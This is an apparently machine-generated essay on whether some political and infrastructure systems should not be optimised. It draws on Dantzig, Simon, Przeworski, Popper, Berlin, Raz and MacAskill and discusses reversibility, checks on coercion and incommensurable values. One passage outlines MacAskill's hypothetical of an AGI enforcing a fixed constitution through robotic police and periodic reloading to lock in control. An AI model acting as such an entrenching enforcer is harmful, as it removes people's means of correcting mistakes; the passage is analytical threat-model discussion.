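# Whether some political, military and infrastructure systems should not be optimised

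## What optimising is, and what declining to optimise could mean

To optimise a system is to choose the available arrangement that scores highest on a stated objective. Airlines do this with crew rosters and refineries with petrol blends, and hardly anyone objects. But a number of philosophers, lawyers, political theorists and engineers hold that some systems should not be optimised, above all the state's power to coerce people once nobody is left who can check it. Their opponents answer that slow and wasteful institutions cause deaths, and that a country that declines to optimise will face rivals that do. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "we should not optimise this" can express several different complaints, some of which a better calculation would resolve.

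Carissimo and Korecki (2023), in *Limits of Optimization*, give a definition broad enough to cover every mathematical use of the word. Take a set of options M and an ordering f of those options. Optimising is the process of choosing an x in M such that

f(x) ≥ f(m) for every m in M,

so that no other option beats x. The ordering must be total, which means that f ranks any two options against each other; a pair that nobody can compare breaks the definition. Usually f is a number, such as a cost in dollars or a delay in minutes, and this number is the *objective*. The set M is a *model*. Each member of it stands for one state the real system could be in, and it records only the quantities that the modeller chose to include. A *constraint* is a condition that every acceptable option must meet, whatever its score. Its effect is to strike options out of M before the ranking begins.

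Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) point out in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* that an option either satisfies a constraint or fails it, and that the constraint gives no reason to prefer one satisfying option to another. The winning option therefore tends to be one that only just satisfies the constraint. For example, a profit-maximising developer whose permit requires a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats will probably build exactly that number.

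*The Diet Problem* (Dantzig, 1990) describes how the mathematician George Dantzig tried to optimise his own diet in the early 1950s, after his doctor ordered him to lose weight. He was working at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. His objective was to feel as full as possible, which he measured as the weight of the food minus the weight of its water. His constraints were the usual nutritional requirements and a limit of 1,500 calories a day. He put data on more than 500 foods on punched cards. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar, because the data listed vinegar as containing no water. He removed vinegar, and the next solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day. Nobody had set a limit on salt; his doctor said most people had enough sense not to need one. Dantzig limited the cubes to three, and the model then prescribed two pounds of bran a day. When he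 limited the bran, it prescribed two pounds of molasses. His wife Anne then took a few ideas from the printouts and put him on a diet of her own, on which he lost 22 pounds.

### From the Pentagon to everything else

Dantzig had invented the method behind that diet. In 1946 he was mathematical adviser to the comptroller of the US Air Force, and colleagues who wanted to keep him at the Pentagon challenged him to mechanise the scheduling of how units were deployed, trained and supplied. In *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, Dantzig (1981) recalls that his first model had no objective, because planners had no means of using one. He gives the example of assigning 70 men to 70 jobs. There are 70! ways to do this, which is more than 10^100 and too many for any computer ever to compare. So the people in charge issued ground rules that cut the possibilities down to what the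 staff could handle.

By mid-1947 Dantzig had decided to make the objective explicit. *George Dantzig*, an interview from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, dates his model to June of that year and the simplex method, his technique for solving it, to August. The method starts at one corner of the region of permitted plans and moves to neighbouring corners that score better until no neighbour does, without having to check most of the possibilities. In the first large test, nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 man-days finding the cheapest adequate diet from 77 foods. It cost $39.69 a year, 24 cents less than the diet the economist George Stigler had found by ingenuity alone.

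Dantzig wanted an explicit objective for a reason besides speed. He writes that a commander asked for his goal will say it is to win the war, but when pressed, a Navy man will say he wants battleships and an Air Force general will say he wants a great fleet of bombers. They have mistaken the means for the end without noticing, and writing the objective down exposes this. This is a real argument for optimising public institutions, and it applies to police chiefs as much as to admirals.

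The method spread quickly. The economist Tjalling Koopmans heard of it from Dantzig in June 1947 and introduced it to younger economists, several of whom later won Nobel Prizes. A memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024) lists production planning, financial planning, marketing and scheduling among its later uses. Phil Tinline's *The Cult of Optimization*, in The Ideas Letter, traces the habit of optimising into software firms, and then into sleep scores and the ranking of warehouse workers.

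When Dantzig first presented linear programming to the Econometric Society, the statistician Harold Hotelling objected that the world is non-linear. The mathematician John von Neumann replied on Dantzig's behalf that anyone with "an application that satisfies the axioms" should use the method, and anyone without one should not. That limit is technical, and better mathematics has since greatly reduced it. Dantzig's RAND colleague Ray Fulkerson, who thought the diet experiment crazy, made a remark closer to politics: "We solve models to obtain optimal schedules of activities for others to follow ..."

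### Efficiency, satisficing and robust optimisation

Three neighbouring ideas are easy to mistake for optimisation or for its opposite.

An arrangement is *efficient*, in the sense economists take from Vilfredo Pareto, if nobody can improve it in one respect without making it worse in another. Carissimo and Korecki use the example of a customer at a fruit stall who refuses to compare apples with oranges. If his money will buy five of each, buying four apples and five oranges is inefficient. But ten apples and no oranges may also be efficient, as may one apple and nine oranges. Efficiency rules out wasteful purchases but doesn't rank the efficient ones. To choose the best one, the customer has to decide how many apples an orange is worth, which he cannot calculate.

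*Satisficing* is economist Herbert Simon's term for taking the first option that is good enough. In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) describes a searcher who forms an aspiration, looks at options as they turn up, and stops at the first one that meets it. The aspiration rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce. Simon came to the idea through the public playgrounds of Milwaukee in the 1930s, where two agencies agreed about the purpose of the programme but argued constantly about its money. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green oasis in a grey city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place for children to play with adult help. They couldn't balance the return on an extra dollar of maintenance against the return on an extra dollar of supervision, as Simon's economics books recommended, because nobody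 had a way to measure either return.

Simon presents satisficing as a way to cope with limited knowledge and computing power, not as an objection to optimising. A manager can look for the best answer in a simplified world or a satisfactory answer in a more realistic one, and Simon thought neither approach was better in general. He also expected the advice about which to choose to change as computers improved. Anyone who objects to optimising a police force only because the calculations are too hard should be ready to drop the objection when the calculations get easier.

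*Robust optimisation* picks the option with the best worst case. Suppose an ambulance can take a bridge, which needs 8 minutes normally and 30 when the bridge is up, or a longer road that always needs 12. If the bridge is up one trip in ten, the bridge route averages 10.2 minutes, which is faster than the road. The robust choice is still the road, because its worst case is 12 minutes and the bridge's is 30. Formally, robust optimisation picks the x that maximises the minimum of f(x, u) over all the circumstances u being considered. This is more cautious than ordinary optimisation, but it is still optimisation, because someone has chosen an objective and the option that scores highest on it is selected.

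### Three complaints that sound alike

Stigler's diet shows what it is for the *objective to be wrong*. It was adequate, and it cost only 24 cents a year more than the true minimum, yet Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) quotes Stigler's own disclaimer that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone." The low-cost diets that professional dieticians drew up cost two or three times as much, because dieticians cared about taste, variety and the standing of different foods. Dantzig's bouillon cubes show what it is for a *constraint to be missing*. (The vinegar was simply an error of fact in the model.)

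These two complaints can be hard to tell apart, since a designer can often treat the same value as either an objective or a constraint, but the choice matters. Laufer and colleagues compare a city that lets private firms maximise profit, provided that they serve poor neighbourhoods to an agreed level, with a city whose transport agency maximises access within a budget. Both approaches account for access and money, but they may produce very different bus services. Making a value the objective is not always an improvement, since, as they observe, a car built only for safety would stay parked.

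A designer can respond to both complaints by changing f or shrinking M and running the calculation again. The strong claim is that *no single objective should govern the domain*, however well designed the objective is. Carissimo and Korecki trace the limits of optimising to the model, the objective and the effects of the process on its own subject. They come close to the strong claim when they discuss whole societies. The members of a society want different things, and picking one goal for all of them is a moral decision that somebody has to make before optimising can start. Laufer and colleagues add that where objectives conflict or people contest them, the right choice is sometimes to refuse to use the tool.

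The strong claim differs from the other two in that a better formula would not satisfy the objector. Adding music to a school ranking will satisfy someone who dislikes it for ignoring music, but not someone who thinks that no ranking should decide which schools survive. Writers move between these positions without saying so. Tinline complains that firms maximise profit and treat pollution as somebody else's problem, which is a complaint about objectives and constraints. He proposes stern limits on inequality, which would be constraints. He also argues that a leader's judgement is preferable to an algorithm in the less calculable parts of life. This is close to the strong claim but not the same, because a leader can pursue one goal as relentlessly as any program. Where the subject is state power, people may be afraid of the leader's judgement itself.

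The strong claim is narrower than it sounds in another way. It leaves officials free to count things, compare policies and set constraints. It also concerns how a decision comes about and says little about the result, for, as Carissimo and Korecki note, an action can turn out to be optimal by some measure although nobody optimised for it. (Whether declining to optimise is itself a kind of optimising is a serious objection, and it needs an argument of its own.)

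### Part and whole

Elections show why it also matters how much of a system someone proposes to optimise. Officials should count votes as quickly and accurately as they can, and should buy a new scanner if it halves the error rate, but nobody should optimise who wins. Even if an economist's model could predict better than any voter which candidate would do most for national income, health or happiness, installing that candidate would not be a better way to run an election. Unlike the count, the election as a whole has no objective to optimise, because its purpose is to let voters decide what the government should pursue.

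The test is useful but has a weakness, because improving a part can change the whole. Laufer and colleagues warn against treating connected decisions as separate, and give the example of a transit authority that first sets the number of carpool lanes and then the toll, although each affects the other. They also cite a case about locks, in which a firm that moves from passwords to fingerprints and then to face recognition can defend every step as better access control, while its users lose some control and some understanding each time. Officials would likewise damage an election while improving the count if they adopted a counting machine that was faster and more accurate than any human team but left nothing that the losing side could recount.

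### Coercion, checks and friction

The cases that trouble people most involve *coercion*, making people comply by force or the threat of force. The term is neutral here. A court that fines a polluter is using coercion, and a state could not stop an assault without it.

A *check* is a person or body able to stop, delay or reverse a use of power without the consent of whoever holds that power. The last condition matters most, because it excludes people such as an adviser whom the president can dismiss for disagreeing, however wise or influential she is. A judge is a check if the president cannot dismiss her and the police obey her orders.

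*Friction* is delay, cost or resistance between a decision and its execution. Tinline quotes *System Error*, a 2021 book by three Stanford academics, on the technologist for whom removing friction from daily life becomes "the paramount goal". Removing it from a shopping site is mostly harmless, but in government friction delays both ambulances and arrests. Checks usually cause friction, but plenty of friction doesn't act as a check. A magistrate can refuse bad warrants, while a slow computer just delays every warrant, good or bad. Optimisation gives no reason to keep either kind of friction unless the objective or a constraint assigns it some value.

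### Traffic lights, a central bank and a secret police

Traffic lights are an easy case. An engineer who minimises the average delay per vehicle has arguably chosen the wrong objective, since a full bus then counts for no more than a car with one person in it. If the timings leave an old man stranded in the middle of the road, a constraint is missing. Both faults are easy to fix, and once they are fixed it is hard to find anyone who thinks the signals should have no objective. The city still has to decide whether the street should carry cars at all, and optimising the signal timings doesn't settle that.

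Central banks are a harder case. Many have an inflation target, often 2 per cent, and critics may think the number is wrong or want a constraint that protects the stability of the banks. Others go further and say the balance between prices and jobs is a political choice that no formula should settle. The usual arrangement partly addresses this objection. Congress, for example, has told the Federal Reserve to pursue both stable prices and maximum employment. The Fed chooses the interest rate and so tries to optimise one part of the system, for goals that Congress can change.

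A secret police force watches and detains people on political grounds and answers only to the ruler. If its chief rewards officers for the number of arrests, they will arrest innocent people, so a reformer changes the objective to threats correctly identified. If officers beat confessions out of people, the reformer adds a constraint against torture. With both reforms working perfectly, the force finds every opponent of the ruler, never mistakes anyone else for one, and harms nobody beyond what the ruler's law allows. Nothing is left to repair, but most people would find this force more frightening than the unreformed one, because it leaves nobody able to replace the ruler or give the force a different task.

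Looking at the parts separately does not help either. A better scanner at a polling station leaves the result with the voters, but a better filing system or a faster interpreter at the secret police adds to the coercive power of the whole. A check would change the case, such as a judge who can refuse a warrant and whom the ruler cannot remove, though the police would see that judge as friction. Most real disputes concern bodies between the bank and the secret police, such as a tax inspectorate, a border force or a counter-terrorism unit. These bodies all coerce people and answer, to varying degrees, to somebody who can stop them, and in some of them an hour's delay can kill.

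## Open-endedness and the argument from mistakes that cannot be undone

The reformed secret police leaves its country with a ruler whom nobody can replace. People mainly fear that such a ruler may be cruel, but even a kind and well-informed one can be wrong about something important, and his country would have no way to change course when people noticed. The same worry applies to constitutions, treaties and moral codes, including ones that nearly everybody likes at first.

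A system is *open-ended* if the people who live under it can still change its goals, rulers and rules. Writers who value open-endedness disagree about what it consists of, which matters when a state has only part of it.

### Parties that lose elections

When Spain was becoming a democracy, its prime minister, Adolfo Suárez, told the new constituent assembly that "the future is not written, because only the people can write it." The political scientist Adam Przeworski (1991) begins *Democracy*, the first chapter of his book *Democracy and the Market*, with this speech, and then defines democracy as "a system in which parties lose elections." An election, a law or a court ruling settles a conflict for the time being. The result binds everyone until somebody changes it according to the rules, and the losers keep the right to stand again, to lobby and to sue. Przeworski describes democratisation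 as "institutionalizing uncertainty", a phrase quoted in graduate students' notes on Wikisum (*Przeworski. 1991. Democracy and the market*).

The uncertainty is about who will win, but the rules have to be predictable. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* gives the reason. A party that has just lost will usually accept the result if it knows there will be another election and doesn't know who will win it. This also helps reconcile two views that Alexander discusses in *Institutionalized Uncertainty, the Rule of Law, and the Sources of Democratic Stability*. Some scholars credit democracy with making outcomes more predictable, while others credit it with making them less so. Both could be right, since a shopkeeper may be sure that the police won't seize her shop after the election without knowing who will win it.

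Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, reduces the idea to a coin toss. The winner takes more than half of a pie, say 70 out of 100, and the loser takes the rest. The loser then decides whether to accept the result or rebel, and the winner decides whether to hold another toss. A loser who thinks fair tosses will continue can expect an average of 50 in each later round, which may well be better than a civil war. If the loser expects no more tosses, he faces 30 for ever and has much more reason to fight. So the prospect of more elections can keep the peace even if voters choose badly. Elections have never been the only way to change governments, however. Przeworski (2024) counts 555 elections that transferred power since the Second World War, and 320 coups, in his lecture slides *Democracy*.

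The French philosopher Claude Lefort wrote that in a democracy the place of power is empty. Marchart (2000), in *Division and Democracy*, warns that this does not mean power has disappeared. Presidents still command armies, but none can occupy that place permanently, as royal families once claimed the right to do by birth. Lefort also wrote of "the dissolution of the markers of certainty". Roughly, nobody can settle who should rule, or what the country is for, by pointing to God, nature or the laws of history, so people have to keep arguing about these questions. Lefort and his collaborator Marcel Gauchet thought the argument helps to hold a society together, because rivals who fight over how to run their country assume that they share it.

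Lefort's definition of democracy is stricter than Przeworski's. A party that leaves office whenever it loses an election while regarding its opponents as usurpers meets Przeworski's definition but not Lefort's.

### Small steps and the means of correction

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher of science Karl Popper recommended "piecemeal social engineering", in which reformers change one institution at a time and try to remedy the worst existing evils instead of aiming at an ideal society. He favoured this mainly because people can learn from small changes. If a government reorganises its hospitals and more patients die, it knows where to look for the cause and can reverse the change. If it rebuilds the whole society at once, nobody can tell which change did the harm, and the planners have a strong motive to silence anyone who complains.

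Small steps can still add up to an irreversible change. The firm that went from passwords to face recognition did so gradually, and a government can close down a free press one licence at a time. The physicist David Deutsch, who draws heavily on Popper, states the rule more directly in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011): do not destroy the means of correcting mistakes. He suggests that all other moral rules might follow from it.

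Under Deutsch's rule, a country may nationalise all its railways, provided that its courts, newspapers and elections survive so that people can find out if this was a mistake. It may not close the only newspaper that reports railway accidents, even though that is a much smaller change, because mistakes in running the railways would then be harder to discover.

The rule does put the procedure for changing course beyond revision. If voters could change everything, they could abolish elections, and their successors could then change nothing. Protecting elections from such a vote means the system isn't completely open-ended. Most people who value open-endedness would accept that limit, and some constitutions contain clauses that no majority can amend. The concession is a limited one because voters can still choose a different course.

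### Indecision, anarchy and variety

A system can settle matters and still be open-ended. When a parliament raises a tax, everybody has to pay it, but the next parliament can lower it. A parliament too divided to pass anything may be less open-ended than a decisive one, since the old laws stay in force whatever the voters want.

Anarchy isn't open-ended either. Schmitter and Karl say in *What Democracy Is* that most if not all of the people involved must know, practise and accept the rules for gaining office and making binding decisions. Where no such rules exist, the strongest group wins, and the losers have no recognised way to gain power later. They can fight again, but people can do that under any dictatorship too.

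Variety and open-endedness are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but a system can have one without the other. An empire with twenty religions and forty languages may have a hereditary ruler and give its subjects no say in the succession. A small town where everyone farms, worships and dresses alike can still replace its council every spring. Variety does make correction easier, because people can compare their own town with a neighbouring one that does things differently, but someone must also be able to act on the comparison.

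### A one-party state that experiments

A state's ruling party could run hundreds of policy trials a year while barring other parties from competing for office. It might try one pension scheme in the north and another in the south, publish the results, copy the successes and drop the failures. China is a partial example. In 1980 it opened a special economic zone at Shenzhen, where officials tried out market rules and foreign investment that they later extended to much of the country.

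Popper would have recognised the small steps, and Deutsch would have to grant that the party corrects many of its mistakes. But Przeworski, in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, calls a regime democratic if and only if people are free to choose governments and to remove them, and by that definition the state is plainly not democratic.

In the terms of the last section, the party compares the options in a set M by an objective f. It wrote f itself, and every option in M keeps the party in charge. Its trials can therefore show that one pension scheme beats another, but not that the country would do better under different rulers. If people come to think that the party is pursuing the wrong goal, they have to persuade the party. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward. Mao Zedong dismissed him, and the famine that the policy had helped to cause continued for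 about two more years.

A ruling party can change its own goals, as China's did with enormous effect after Mao's death. But the experimenting state is open-ended about means and not about who rules, and its goals can change only when its leaders allow it. It is still much better than a one-party state that never experiments, and it may learn about pensions faster than a democracy in which every new government scraps its predecessor's trials.

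### We may be wrong

The argument from mistakes that cannot be undone has two premises. The first is that we may be wrong about what is good or how to achieve it. The second is that some arrangements remove our means of discovering such a mistake or changing course. It follows that, other things being equal, an arrangement we can reverse is better than one we can't. The argument doesn't establish how much better, so a reversible arrangement could still be worse overall if its disadvantages were large enough.

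History supports the first premise. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) observes that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishment and rigid rank. Often the wrong wasn't obvious even to the victims. He and Moorhouse add that most moral outlooks also condemn the present, for different reasons: environmentalists point to the loss of species, opponents of abortion to over 70 million abortions a year, and cosmopolitans to millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases. These outlooks can't all be right, but if any one of them is, the world is making a very large mistake now.

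MacAskill drew a practical conclusion from this in an earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*. Stein, reviewing the book in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, explains its central metaphor, in which society is molten glass that people should keep fluid so that later generations, who will probably know better, can still shape it.

### Whether anything stays locked

The second premise is harder to establish, because so little has lasted. Rulers die, their heirs want other things, and wars and inventions upset plans. But *lock-in*, a state of affairs that people can no longer reverse by ordinary means, has happened on a smaller scale. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the same series, MacAskill cites the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against them in 1209 that killed about 200,000 people, and by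 1350 nobody in Europe practised their religion.

MacAskill expects technology to remove many of the things that used to limit such control. His main example depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less all the intellectual work that people do. A dominant government would

1. build an AGI whose goal was to enforce a particular constitution;
2. put it in charge of robotic police and soldiers, which would also stop anyone from building disloyal ones;
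3. store copies in several places;
4. reload the original from time to time, to check that later versions hadn't drifted.

He compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the American constitution meant. The scheme requires a machine that reliably keeps the goal its makers gave it, which nobody yet knows how to build. It also requires a single power to dominate all others, or at least a country strong enough to keep outsiders away permanently.

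A ruler needn't have all of this ready at the start. A world government that is very likely to hold power for 10 years could use them to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seven such stages, each twice as long as the last, would cover 1,270 years, but with a 90 per cent chance of success at each stage, the chance of completing all seven is only about 48 per cent. To last much longer, the government would have to become more secure with every stage, and MacAskill thinks that better surveillance, longer lives and fewer surprises would make this possible.

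He also finds "lock-in" an awkward word, since the people in power could often change a locked arrangement but won't. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of society becomes locked in when people's uncertainty about its long-run outcome falls sharply. The two definitions differ in the case of a dictator who might some day repent. His subjects can't change anything by ordinary means, yet the long-run outcome may still be uncertain. The subjects' position is the one that matters for the argument from mistakes, because they can't correct an error that he refuses to see.

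### The price of keeping an option

Economists have a way to value reversibility. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered an authority deciding whether to develop a natural area. Development is permanent, and the authority will later know more about what the area is worth untouched. If it develops now, it can't use what it learns. They showed that even an authority that is indifferent to risk should count this loss against development, and should therefore develop less than it would if it simply compared expected benefits. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year, showing that a planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average, and treats the averages as certain, will choose the irreversible option too often.

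The same reasoning fits a political arrangement. Suppose a new constitution will turn out to be good with probability 0.6 and bad with probability 0.4. It yields 10 in each period if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and there are two periods. If the founders lock it in, the expected value is

0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × (−20) = 4.

Now suppose they keep it revisable, which costs an amount c in each period, for elections, courts, delays and arguments. After the first period everybody finds out whether the constitution is good. If it is bad, they replace it with something that yields 0. The expected value is

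0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × (−10) − 2c = 8 − 2c.

The revisable version is better whenever c is below 2. If the probability of being good is p, the condition is c < 5(1 − p), so at p = 0.99 revisability is worth having only if c is below 0.05 per period. The argument weakens as confidence grows, and it disappears for someone who is certain.

But the size of the possible harm matters as well. If a bad constitution would cause a loss of 100 per period instead of 10, the threshold at p = 0.99 rises from 0.05 to 0.5. So a person can be quite sure that a leader is honest and still want elections. The result also depends on whose confidence goes into the formula. Many people in slave-owning societies would have put 0.99 on their own arrangements, and a ruler who has silenced his critics will hear little that might lower his estimate.

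The example favours revisability by assuming that people always discover a bad constitution and always manage to replace it. If they succeed only half the time, the threshold at p = 0.6 falls from 2 to 1. If they never learn anything, they gain nothing from the option and still lose what they gave up to keep it. The experimenting one-party state has this problem with errors about the party itself.

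The example also assumes that people never throw out a good constitution by mistake. MacAskill points out that declining to lock in good values can look reckless, because a fascist movement might win later. Suppose people have a 1 in 100 chance of wrongly discarding a good constitution after the first period. At p = 0.6 this lowers the threshold only from 2 to 1.97, but at p = 0.99 it removes almost all of the option's value. So when people have very good reason to be confident, as they do that slavery is wrong, they may reasonably make a rule hard to repeal.

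Learning takes time too, and there may not be enough of it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the last century's history running ten times as fast while people think at their usual speed. The Cuban missile crisis would then have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote afterwards that if the Americans had had to decide within a day, they would probably have chosen a far riskier course. A right to change course in four years is of little use if the next irreversible decision has to be made within days.

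### Steering towards a narrow target

The *Better Futures* essays also contain the most direct challenge to open-endedness. MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and that the future will then be 10 per cent as good as the best one feasible. The expected value of the future is therefore 8 per cent of the best. Removing the risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as much.

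The figure of 10 per cent may seem low. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a world they call common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people live in peace, free and very happy, on an unspoiled Earth. They argue that even this world might lose most of the value available, because its people might be wrong about how many lives there should be, what makes a life go well, or what they owe to conscious software. They suggest treating the value of the future as a product of many such factors, so that one very low factor makes the whole product low. Moderate errors also compound, so ten factors at 90 per cent each give a future worth about 35 per cent of the best.

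If that is right, then people who hit the target "must have deliberately optimised towards it", as the two authors put it. A society that keeps every possibility open and aims at nothing would almost certainly miss. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill says that a near-best future is very unlikely by default and that people will have to try very hard to bring it about.

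The companion essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), adds a reason to doubt that open societies will find their own mistakes. Much past progress against discrimination and cruelty happened because the victims organised, protested and went on strike. Humans slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, which may be a moral catastrophe if chickens feel pain, but chickens can't organise or protest. Future engineers might also design conscious machines that never complain. Free elections do little to reveal mistakes whose victims can't vote or speak for themselves, although they let other people campaign for them.

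One answer is that a narrow target is dangerous for people who steer as well as for people who drift. If small errors destroy most of the value, a government that confidently pursues the wrong future will also miss the target, and it may have removed the means of changing course. The same essay gives the example of people who think well-being is pleasant experience and people who think it is getting what one wants. Both groups now agree about curing diseases and ending poverty. As technology lets each group pursue its own ideal further, their recommendations diverge, until one group is aiming at a state of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any wants in it. Choosing the wrong objective therefore does more harm as people get better at optimising.

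A second answer is that MacAskill needs a total ordering of futures, as any optimiser does, and also a scale, to say that one future is worth 10 per cent of another. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that some reasonable moral views treat certain outcomes as incomparable. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a contributor writing as a co-author also warns against assuming that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best must be barren or hollow, since it could be wonderful by any ordinary standard.

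MacAskill thinks that we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for what he calls *viatopia*, a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best outcome. He says this plausibly means a very low risk of catastrophe, many moral outlooks flourishing together, many futures still available, and careful thought before major decisions. That is much closer to open-endedness than the phrase about optimising suggests. But part of the challenge remains, because keeping possibilities available is only useful if somebody eventually works out which of them are good.

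### Acting now, deciding later

People who keep every option open can end up never acting. A couple who won't buy any house because a better one may come on the market will keep renting for ever. Refusing to act can also have irreversible results, as when a patient dies while a regulator is reviewing the drug that would have saved him.

The constitutional example gives part of the reply. If the chance that the constitution is good were only 0.4, locking it in would have an expected value of −4, so nobody should do it. The revisable version would yield 2 − 2c, so it would be worth trying as long as c was below 1. Being able to go back lets people try things that would otherwise be too risky. Waiting also teaches them nothing about the constitution, because they can learn about it only by trying it.

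Laws that expire are one way to act without committing permanently. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after some period, such as 20 years, unless lawmakers reauthorise them. Thomas Jefferson similarly told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force and not of right." A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started under interim agreements, began to negotiate permanent ones five years later, and brought these into force four years after that. Countries other than the United States were readier to join because the first terms were temporary.

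Expiry dates let opponents end a good law through deadlock whenever it comes up for renewal, and investors and minorities may want assurances that last longer than 20 years. Delaying some decisions, though, does very little harm. Forethought suggests that new space treaties could make any claim to resources outside the solar system conditional on international agreement. Almost nobody would lose anything by this today, and it would keep open a choice about nearly all the resources that people will ever be able to use.

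A more ambitious proposal is the *long reflection*, which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have discussed. Humanity would first make itself reasonably safe from catastrophe, then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, working out what is good before doing anything permanent on a large scale. MacAskill mentions it as one form that viatopia could take. The long reflection answers the charge of drifting, because people would be looking for the target, and the charge of paralysis, because ordinary life and politics would carry on in the meantime.

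Somebody would have to enforce a long reflection. If one country can gain a permanent advantage by settling space or redesigning its citizens while the others reflect, each will be tempted to go first. Forethought describes slowing down AI as a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which each side fears that the other will cheat, and is hopeful mainly because the two countries can watch each other and respond. An authority strong enough to hold every country back for centuries would remove the temptation, but it would be hard to replace if it turned out to be wrong. People who want a long reflection in order to avoid lock-in would have to explain how to keep that authority from becoming permanent.

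Reflection may not produce agreement either. Forethought compares people who have done little moral thinking to walkers who have gone ten metres from the same starting point. The walkers are still close together, but that is no reason to expect them to be close after a hundred miles. With better evidence and superhumanly capable advisers, people would make fewer factual mistakes, but they might still want different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think the most likely route to a very good future is for groups with different values to trade and compromise, which they can do only while no group can impose its values on the rest.

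## The arguments from conflicting values and limited knowledge

An optimiser needs a single ranking of all the options and enough knowledge to find the best one. People who bargain need only agree on an outcome they can all accept, even if they disagree about which is best. Many philosophers doubt that such a ranking is possible in politics, because liberty, security, equality and mercy seem to have no common scale. Many economists and social scientists doubt that anybody has the necessary knowledge. If either doubt is right, it is a reason not to govern a society by any single objective.

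### Values without a common scale

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1969) observed in *Two Concepts of Liberty* that political theory exists because people disagree about the ends of life. If everyone agreed on the ends, only questions about means would remain, and these would be "not political but technical". Berlin did not expect such agreement, and he dismissed as "demonstrably false" the belief that a single formula could harmonise all human ends. He insisted that giving up liberty is a loss even when the gain is worth it. For example, a government that taps more phones may catch more bombers, but its citizens still lose some liberty.

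This view, *pluralism*, doesn't rule out an optimum by itself. A family's wishes to stay warm and to save money conflict every winter, but the family may still know exactly where it wants the thermostat. The argument against optimising also needs the claim that in some conflicts no ranking of the options is correct. Berlin was not always clear about how far beyond pluralism he meant to go, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds "many ambiguities and even obscurities" in his account.

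The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made that claim in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He called two options *incommensurable* if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The sign of this is that improving one slightly need not make it better than the other. Raz also thought that some goods partly consist in refusing to compare them with others. On his view, a woman who can name the sum for which she would drop a friend shows that she doesn't really understand friendship. Many people feel similarly about a judge who would jail an innocent man if it saved the public enough money.

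The philosopher Ruth Chang built an argument on the same test. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, retells it with her example of two desserts. A diner tries an apple pie and a lemon sorbet, cares only about how they taste to her, and finds neither tastier. If they were equally tasty, adding whipped cream, which she likes, to the pie would make it tastier than the sorbet, but often she still finds neither tastier. Chang concludes that the desserts are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

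No numerical objective can represent this. Suppose that u gives each dessert a number. Neither dessert is better, so u(pie) = u(sorbet). The cream improves the pie, so

u(pie with cream) > u(pie) = u(sorbet),

and the pie with cream must beat the sorbet. But the diner says it doesn't, so no such u exists.

The lack of a common unit of measurement would not have been enough to show this. Goodman follows Chang in calling things "incommensurable" when they merely lack such a unit, which is a weaker sense than Raz's, and points out that such things are often easy to rank. Nobody can say how many times better it is to fall in love than to watch television, but few people would hesitate to rank falling in love higher.

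The same test seems to work on laws. Suppose legislators are comparing a law that lets the police hold a suspect without charge for 2 days with one that allows 14, and after months of argument they think neither is better overall. Adding a daily phone call home to the 14-day law would improve it but would probably not settle which law is better, so the original two laws were not equally good.

The comparison with desserts is weaker than it looks, however. Chang can rule out ignorance because the diner is the authority on how things taste to her, but legislators have no such authority on what liberty is worth. They may be so unsure that a difference of one phone call wouldn't settle the question, even though a correct ranking exists. The philosopher John Broome suggests instead that "better" may be vague in such cases, as "bald" is for a man with some hair left. If he is right, several rankings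 are equally acceptable, and an official who builds one of them into a formula has made a choice that the values don't determine.

### Majorities that go round in circles

A democrat may reply that the voters can supply the ranking. Suppose a council of three has the money for one new building.

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | clinic | library | police station |
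| Ben | library | police station | clinic |
| Cora | police station | clinic | library |

Ana and Cora prefer the clinic to the library. Ana and Ben prefer the library to the police station. Ben and Cora prefer the police station to the clinic. So whatever the council builds, two of its three members would have preferred the same alternative. Each councillor can rank the buildings from best to worst, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so they don't produce a ranking. If the council votes on two buildings first and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the result.

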